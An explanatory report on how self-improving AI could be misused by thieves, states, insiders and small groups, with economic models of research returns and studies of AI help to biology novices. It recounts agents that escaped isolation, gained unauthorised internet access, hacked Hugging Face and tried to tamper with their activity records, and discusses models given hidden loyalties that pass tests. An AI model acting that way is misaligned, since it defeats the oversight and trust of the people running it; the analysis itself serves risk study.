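# Malicious use of self-improving AI, and why dangerous research is hard to keep secret

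## What is self-improving AI, and what does secrecy have to do with its misuse?

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that does some or all of the work of building better AI. In the fullest version, a system would design its successor, write the code, run the experiments and test the result, and the successor would then do the same job better. Several companies are trying to build such a system, and AI already does much of their AI development under human supervision.

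A system like that would also be valuable to a malicious actor, meaning a state, group, company insider or individual who intends to use AI to cause serious harm or gain illegitimate power. Such an actor could use it to obtain better AI, then use that AI to break into computer networks, design weapons or control other people. Keeping the system from malicious actors depends partly on secrecy, so that they can neither get a copy nor learn how to build one. Weapons programmes have relied on this kind of secrecy and have often failed to keep it.

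### Basic terms

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers little by little until the model performs well. Training can take months and a great deal of money, but the finished weights hold the model's abilities, so anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model.

Compute means computer chips and the time spent running them. A developer that uses its data centre for a week to train a new model has less compute for paying customers that week. Nobody can copy compute the way they can copy a file, so anyone who wants more has to buy it, rent it or break into somebody else's.

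Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train and run. Suppose a laboratory finds that presenting the training data in a certain order produces an equally good model with half the compute. The idea might fit on one page, and an employee who moves to a rival could remember it without taking any documents.

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, building and testing better AI systems. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, divides that work into engineering (writing code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research. An AI that codes an experiment someone else thought of automates part of the engineering, while one that also proposes the experiment, reads the results and chooses what to try next automates the research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a review of the evidence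 from September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an early example of automated research: a pipeline that generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. They note that workshops can be laxer than the main conference.

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI helps develop better AI, which then speeds up further improvements. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train models. Its developer uses the savings to train a better model, which finds the next savings sooner. If this feedback loop is strong enough, it could produce an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less.

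Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A study of how a virus gets past the immune system helps people who design vaccines, but it could also help someone who wants a vaccine to fail. AI research is also dual-use. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful both to owners who want to fix them and to intruders who want to exploit them.

### From Good's machine to the automated laboratory

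I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the classic argument in 1966, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He considered a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

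Good's argument does not show that a machine able to design a better machine could do so quickly, or that the tenth improvement would be as easy to find as the first. Good also started with a machine that beats people at everything, without explaining how anyone would build one.

Chan and colleagues assume much less at the start. In their account, AI only has to become good at AI research, which companies may well automate before most other work because it is largely digital and has clear measures of success. The group of twenty-two includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They list four frictions that might slow or stop the self-improvement loop: improvements get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time. They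 conclude that the existing evidence is consistent with an intelligence explosion but mixed, and that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set one off, though newer systems are probably getting close.

### How far automation has gone

AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

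Code is a poor measure of research, though. A researcher at METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave some reasons in a July note. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing. Much of it may also be low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Research also needs compute, so researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double overall progress, according to a guess in the note.

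Anthropic published a more direct measure in September. Its R&D Automation Index grades the company's research and development tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August Claude "led" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, which means doing large chunks under close direction. None of the work reached AL5. Mint explains in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that an AI at that level would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human help.

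OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said in September that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that take a few days, under human direction. It hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Chan and colleagues note that one of its current models, GPT-6, still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, though it takes them hours or days.

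During the autumn, Anthropic changed its answer to the separate question of whether all this automation speeds up AI progress. Its safety policy includes a threshold for such acceleration. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that follows Anthropic's filings, that the company crosses this threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold and was fairly confident that the speed-up of 2025 had causes other than AI.

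METR read the unredacted version of that risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures, which is practically two for an estimate of this kind. Even so, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

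On the same day, 5 November, METR published a larger study of Anthropic, based on eleven weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. It found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, according to The Indian Express. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain, as CNA reports in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

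Five days later Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, the company based this view on what it expects of future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed in current models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company is heading. But the August finding of no twofold acceleration is now out of date, and the claim that replaces it is partly a forecast.

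Nearly all of these numbers come from the companies they describe. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for the automation index, that Claude studied how staff and AI did them, and that a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Staff surveys have their own problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a small survey of a kind that people find hard to answer accurately. The same caution applies to METR's later finding that employees with Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The direction of the effect seems well established, but its size is much less certain.

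### Misuse and loss of control

People can use a powerful AI system to do harm, or the system can act against the people who run it. An incident in July 2026 was an example of the second, which is called loss of control. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. As Chan and colleagues recount, the agents went beyond their task. They coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation, hacked into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity.

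If an employee had directed the same agents to rob Hugging Face, that would have been misuse. The damage might have looked much the same to the victim, but misuse and loss of control have different remedies. To prevent loss of control, developers try to make AI systems follow their operators' intentions and to catch them when they do not. Success would not stop misuse and may even help it, because Good's docile machine would also be docile towards a thief. Misuse depends on who holds the system and what they want from it. The two problems can overlap, since a thief who runs a stolen system carelessly may lose control of it. But this report focuses on deliberate misuse because secrecy is mainly a defence against people.

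### What secrecy protects, and what it hides

A malicious actor could obtain self-improving AI without inventing it, either by copying the weights of an existing system or by learning the methods behind it and building another. The actor might also want only the system's discoveries, because an AI that does research will produce some results that are dangerous in themselves, such as a way to break into widely used software. A developer can try to keep all three secret, but weights are easier to protect because they are stored on machines the developer can lock down. Methods are harder to protect because the people who use them remember them, and a discovery can be kept secret by one developer and still be made independently by someone else.

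Anthropic's handling of the METR study is a recent example of secrecy about methods. METR discloses at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" and would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also cited commercial sensitivity, and he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

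This defence is reasonable, and a malicious actor would presumably want the roadmap. But outsiders need some of the withheld information to test Anthropic's conclusion that the threshold has been met. The filing that declares this relies on expectations about future models, and METR could not share forecasts for those models.

Secrecy about the models themselves has a similar effect. In 2025, researchers who spoke to Transformer for *When AI starts writing itself* thought that companies' best internal models were only about one release ahead of the public ones, because investors reward a visible lead. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the nonprofit Forethought, warned that this could change once internal AI drove most of the progress. By the autumn of 2026, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic had three internal models better than any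 the public had seen. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still make a case for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate if one looked only at public models, but not if one included the internal ones. Outsiders without access to those models were therefore missing much of the evidence that progress had sped up.

Secrecy can also hide misuse, because the holder of the system may be the malicious actor. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to the most advanced systems could threaten institutions, for example through targeted persuasion of key decision-makers. Secrecy that keeps a foreign spy away from the weights would also keep a regulator or a journalist from noticing what an executive or an official was doing with them. One way to protect the methods without hiding the holder's conduct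 is to let independent evaluators see the evidence and give the public only their conclusions. METR had this kind of access only with Anthropic's consent. The company invited the evaluators in and decided what to redact, and METR did not get all the data it asked for.

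## What would an AI that automates AI research add to a malicious actor's power?

A thief who steals a model's weights and has enough chips to run it can use the model immediately. If the model can do AI research, the thief can also use it to improve itself. How much this adds to the thief's power depends on which improvements require research, and on how fast that research goes with much less compute than the developer has.

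### What a thief could do with the weights

The easiest way for a malicious actor to use such an AI is to run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate how much research a developer could do this way once AI reaches expert level. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. OpenAI's capacity is therefore equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count per task is off by a factor of ten. The estimate assumes the expert-level system would cost about as much to run as current ones. On the same figures, a thief who wanted the equivalent of 10,000 researchers would need a two-thousandth of OpenAI's capacity. A thief can run copies of any stolen model without doing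 any research, and only the supply of chips limits the number.

A malicious actor needs little research to remove the developer's restrictions. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and they also monitor how customers use them and can close accounts. The monitoring stops once the model runs on someone else's machines. The model's tendency to refuse remains in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can weaken it with further training. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, observe that a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up all control over the model and cannot reverse the decision. The developer also loses control permanently if the weights are stolen.

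A thief might then specialise the model by training it further on material from one harmful field. An ordinary engineer can do a basic version of this if good training material already exists. If it doesn't, someone has to create the material, design tests that show whether the model is improving, and work out what went wrong when it isn't. An AI that can do this research replaces a team the thief may not have. American and British government AI institutes warned in a joint report about agents that "aid the development of AI systems specialized to cause harm" (quoted in Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*).

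Cutting the cost of running the model is also partly ordinary engineering. A thief can apply published techniques to any stolen model, but going beyond them takes research. The gains could be large, since a thief who halves the computing power each copy needs can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though some of that came from better hardware. Some savings are more limited. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code is already 50% efficient, research can at most double its efficiency.

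Training a successor is the most demanding step, and the one where automated research matters most. It takes new methods, data, a lot of compute and people who know how to combine them. A thief with an ordinary model would have to recruit those people. Clymer and colleagues warn that a thief with a system that automates research could build more powerful AI without them, and that leaked systems could keep improving after the leak.

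They propose a danger threshold for such systems, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. An AI crosses it if it can improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little compute and no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills. But they count anything under 100 times what the leading developers use for training as "little compute", so improving a system that crosses the threshold could still be far too expensive for most thieves. They also say that AI may never cross the threshold.

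### Would each improvement make the next one faster?

Whether recursive self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, or r. Suppose AI does all AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. If doubling cumulative research effort doubles the software's efficiency, r is 1 and the two effects balance. If doubling the effort quadruples the efficiency, r is 2. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

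Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation, in which the quality of software, A, grows according to dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the amount of research labour, λ is the return to adding researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast because they duplicate each other's work. Under full automation, E rises in proportion to A, so each doubling of A takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where r = λ/β.

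The table shows what this means if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Fifth doubling | First five doublings together (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 9 months | 33 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.8 months | 15 months |

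The three cases look similar for about the first year and then diverge. Chan and colleagues do the same calculation with averages of published estimates, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. If the doubling times kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. That is impossible, and Chan and colleagues accept that the model breaks down at the extreme, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chip speed is limited.

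Those averages come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1.

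Ho and Whitfill also acknowledge that their measure of research effort, the number of papers published in a field, misses ideas that come from elsewhere. Language models, for instance, rely on residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to computer vision research. A broader measure that included academic work would probably show slower growth in effort, which would make r higher. Chan and colleagues describe a bias in the other direction. Software and compute grew together over the period, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on more compute. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

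In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) splits r, the returns to research, into two numbers. The usual model treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computing students would do better research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. Efficiency returns measure how fast research increases the amount of AI labour that a given set of chips supplies. Capability returns measure how fast research relieves the bottleneck of tasks that only humans can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if both exceed 1. He estimates efficiency returns at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and capability returns at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22).

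Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Together, these estimates make an explosion plausible, but they are too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

They also have little bearing on the theft of a model today, because most of them assume that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much improvements in AI currently speed up AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, and calculate that a one-point rise would have to make AI research and development at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself without more chips or staff. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9%, though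 it has been rising. For now, a stolen system would still need human researchers to keep it improving.

### A developer and a thief with the same weights

Suppose that AI research is fully automated, that a developer runs 1,000,000 research agents, and that a thief with the same weights runs 10,000. The thief's initial pace is 0.01^λ of the developer's, which is 1% if λ is 1 and 10% if λ is 0.5. A low λ helps the thief because the developer's extra agents then add little to its pace. If the developer's software takes 4.5 months to double in efficiency, the thief's takes more than 37 years if λ is 1 and nearly four years if λ is 0.5. If λ is 1.40, the average that Chan and colleagues use, the thief's pace is less than 0.2% of the developer's.

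In this model, an r above 1 eventually leads to an explosion for the thief too, but the thief goes through the same stages as the developer much more slowly. With r at 1.5 and λ at 1, the developer's software becomes 32 times as efficient in 15 months, while the thief's improves by about 2%.

Stealing the weights brings a thief to the developer's current level, but doesn't let the thief progress as fast. At the end of those 15 months, stealing the weights again would give the thief the 32-fold gain at once, far more than the 10,000 agents could produce in a lifetime. So the developer will pull far ahead if the thief steals its weights only once, but not if the thief can steal them every year.

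These numbers depend heavily on who the thief is. A state that could run half as many agents as the developer would start at 50% of the developer's pace if λ is 1, or 71% if λ is 0.5. It would have little need to steal again.

### Do other limits hold back a thief more than a developer?

The example leaves out the chips that agents would need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly feed into a public product, and only 10% went to final training runs. A thief who used every chip to run agents would have none left to test the agents' proposals.

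How much this slows research depends on whether thinking can substitute for experiments. If the two are complements, more ideas help little without more compute to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of an economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but did not get a clear answer. Tadepalli notes that their estimates range from perfect complements to substitutes. Chan and colleagues conclude that compute would prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody yet knows whether they have to.

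The correction could change whether r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill find that if compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input, which is a common assumption, all their estimates of r shrink by a factor of three and fall below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes another common formula. With its main parameter set to a value that makes labour and compute complements, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

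A 30-fold speed-up would still be enormous for a developer, but the same ceiling would restrict a thief much more. If the formula scales down in proportion, a thief with a hundredth of the developer's compute could reach at most about a third of the pace the developer had before it used any AI researchers. The thief also could not test ideas at full scale, and some ideas only help at that scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training methods have become 2.5 times as efficient each year at the scale of the leading models, but only 1.5 times at small scale.

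Data is a weaker obstacle for a thief who wants to automate research. The stolen weights already contain much of what the model learned from data the thief has never seen. In mathematics and coding, models can also learn from their own successful attempts, and a thief can set this up as well as a developer can. This method works less well in fields such as biology, where Chan and colleagues expect progress to depend more on slow and expensive feedback from the real world. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which have effects elsewhere. A stolen system might get steadily better at AI research without getting much better at whatever the thief wanted it for.

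They also point out that a company with better AI earns more and can spend the money on chips and data to improve its AI further. A thief who has to stay hidden can't openly sell access to the stolen model, and so mostly misses out on this revenue. A government, however, can pay for chips and data with taxes.

The tasks that AI cannot do limit a thief severely at first, but less as more research is automated. In Tadepalli's model, people have to do those tasks, which limits how much research a group can do, however many AIs it has. Under his central assumptions, automating half of all research tasks lets a staff do at most about 6 times as much research as before, and automating 90% raises the limit to about 370 times. The multiple is the same for everyone, but the developer has perhaps a thousand researchers and a small criminal group has ten. At full automation, the limit disappears and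 the size of the staff stops mattering. This is the strongest reason to think that automated research helps malicious actors in particular, since many of them could find money and chips more easily than a thousand willing experts.

Finally, some steps take a long time. A training run for a leading model can last three months or more. A thief who steals the model's weights skips that run and can keep improving the model with shorter rounds of extra training. But at today's efficiency, a thief with a hundredth of the developer's chips would need 25 years to train a full successor that takes the developer three months.

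### Why a thief who falls behind can still be dangerous

Most of these comparisons favour the developer, but a thief could do many kinds of harm without overtaking the developer. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls over time, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model each year, which keeps the biggest spenders ahead. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in large developers' models and then spread to others.

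Both effects apply to the thief. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, the 25-year training run would need only a hundredth of the compute after about two and a half years, and the thief's chips could then finish it in three months. The thief only has to learn about those improvements, not make them. By then the developer would have something much better, but the thief would have a model as good as the successor model the developer had two and a half years earlier.

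Whether that is enough depends on the harm. In some uses of AI, the thief competes directly against other systems. Pilz and colleagues mention trading, where a small advantage in performance can bring most of the rewards, and a thief with an older model would usually lose. Breaking into computers is partly similar, because defenders with better models may find and fix the flaws first, if they install the fixes.

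Other harms need only a fixed level of ability. If a model can give a capable group the help it lacks with a biological weapon, it can still do so after the developer has built a model ten times as good. The better model could help with vaccines, but Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. The timing of these harms depends on when the thief reaches the necessary level. If the stolen weights are already good enough, the thief reaches it on the day of the theft and doesn't need automated research. If they fall a little short, even slow research may make up the difference.

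A developer's lead may also shrink because many tasks have a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues note that computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters and smaller developers can catch up. If a harmful task has a similar ceiling, a thief whose system gets close to it can do nearly as much damage as someone with the most advanced system in the world.

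## Who could misuse it, and to do what?

The thief in these examples starts with fewer chips than the developer, but other malicious actors start with far more. A government may have its own data centres and an army, and an executive at an AI company can use the system without stealing it. The harm any of them could do depends largely on what they already control.

### States

To use self-improving AI against other states, a government needs large numbers of advanced chips, the electricity to run them, and an industry that can build what the AI designs. Only a few governments have all three. Chan and colleagues warn that one of them could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. For example, two states might be developing weapons at the same pace, with one a year ahead. If AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the follower's, the lead grows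 from one year to ten within a year.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that such a lead might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their critical infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also prevent that retaliation, perhaps by locating the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear powers hide so that some of their missiles would survive a first strike.

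A government can also use the system against its own population, even without a lead over other countries. Dictators depend on many people, such as police officers who make arrests and soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. Any of them can refuse, warn the victims or change sides. Chan and colleagues expect that automating key state functions could reduce a ruler's need for this cooperation. Surveillance would also need fewer people. OpenAI can generate 10 trillion tokens a day, which is 100,000 for each person in a country of 100 million and far more than most people say and write in a day. A government with a fraction of that capacity could have AI read and comment on nearly everything its citizens write.

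Rivals may attack before a leading state has gained any of these powers. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think preventive war is especially plausible if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate the others. Such a promise is hard to believe because the state could break it once nobody could punish it for doing so. Rivals might also start a war because they wrongly believe such a weapon exists.

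But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would let a state dominate others. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. A state at level 30 might well overpower one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could overpower one at level 29. They also cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states rarely turn such advances into military dominance quickly. Military strength depends on large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics has been too slow for AI to build them quickly. Rivals that fall behind can also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

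This argument is a good reply to the fear that a state with a few months' lead will conquer the world. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because cyberweapons are software and don't need factories. It doesn't help the citizens of a repressive state, who have no AI programme with which to catch up.

### Insiders and leaders

An employee of an AI company doesn't need to buy chips or steal anything, because the company provides both the system and the compute. Employees also get the best models first. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Some staff may also use versions without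 the usual safety restrictions, which companies keep partly to test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

An insider could use such a model directly for a cyberattack or a weapon, copy its weights for someone else, or tamper with the training of its successors. Delaney and colleagues expect automated AI research to widen the gap between internal and public models, because a company may not want to sell its competitors a model that speeds up research. Senior insiders are the hardest to stop, since they can often decide who monitors the system and who sees the results.

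In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. A coup normally fails if enough soldiers refuse to follow the plotters' orders or enough officials refuse to keep the state running. If AI can do their work, the plotters no longer need to win them over.

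Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. A few people at an AI company or in government could keep the most capable system to themselves and use its superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them. Or the head of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve their users but work for that person at critical moments.

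Automated research makes it much easier to hide a secret loyalty in a model. At present, an executive who wanted to do this would need help from engineers, and any of them might talk. If AI did the research, the executive could order the current model to build the loyalty into its successor. The successor would behave normally in tests. It would do most of the work of designing and checking the next model, so it could pass the loyalty on without further orders. If the army and the ministries later bought these models, they would all be using AI loyal to the executive, and perhaps only two or three people would ever have known about the plan.

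The evidence for this is still mostly theoretical. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that current models lack the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to scheme on someone's behalf in this way, but that models may develop them soon. The unequal access that the argument starts from already exists.

Someone plotting a coup would still face opponents with AI of their own. Rival companies and other branches of government could use it to look for hidden loyalties or to resist the coup, and Chan and colleagues list this spread of capabilities among the things that could preserve checks on power. Armies also still consist mainly of people, and robots would have to be built before they could replace soldiers. A ruler who did replace the army with AI would have nobody left to stop the AI if it turned out to have aims of its own.

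These objections are convincing as long as several developers have systems of similar quality. They become much weaker if automated research puts one company far ahead, or if a government buys all its AI from a single supplier.

### Small groups and individuals

A terrorist cell or a lone attacker has little money, few chips and few experts. But there are a great many small groups and individuals, and it may take only one to cause a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) generalises this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies with mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck, and he points out that people can't uninvent a technology.

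One of his examples is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In reality, a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. But the physicists who discovered how to release nuclear energy did not know beforehand that making a bomb would be so hard. If anyone could have made one at home from common materials, cities might not have survived. If only one person in ten million wanted to use such a bomb, that would still be 800 people in a population of eight billion.

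Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim to know that it is true.

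His possible remedies are unattractive. They include much stronger global governance and extremely effective policing, which might mean watching everyone all the time. A repressive state would want the same surveillance for other reasons.

Self-improving AI matters to this argument because it could speed up the invention of new technologies, including dangerous ones, and could replace the experts a small group can't recruit. Some groups would certainly try to kill large numbers of people. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Researchers have tried to measure how much AI would help such a group.

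### How much does AI help a novice?

Two studies from February 2026 tested models of about the same generation on biological tasks and got very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices questions and computer tasks from eight test sets relevant to biosecurity. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked in only one condition, typically on one long task.

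With AI, the novices were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On four test sets, Zhang and colleagues could compare them with experts who had the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI did better on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores may understate their ability. The AI models often scored higher alone than with a novice, which suggests the novices weren't making full use of them.

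The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to leading AI models and the internet, and gave the other 76 only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked their answers. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

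The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further on the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success, made no difference, or more than doubled it.

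The trial was too small to be conclusive because the tasks proved much harder than its designers had planned for. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models and better tools could help more.

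One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing rather than from documents. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after watching somebody do it. The models were also often wrong. They suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and novices have trouble spotting such mistakes.

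In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that frequent bad advice, as well as a lack of tacit knowledge, had held the novices back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial is therefore less reassuring about current systems, though better advice alone might not have enabled the novices to finish the work.

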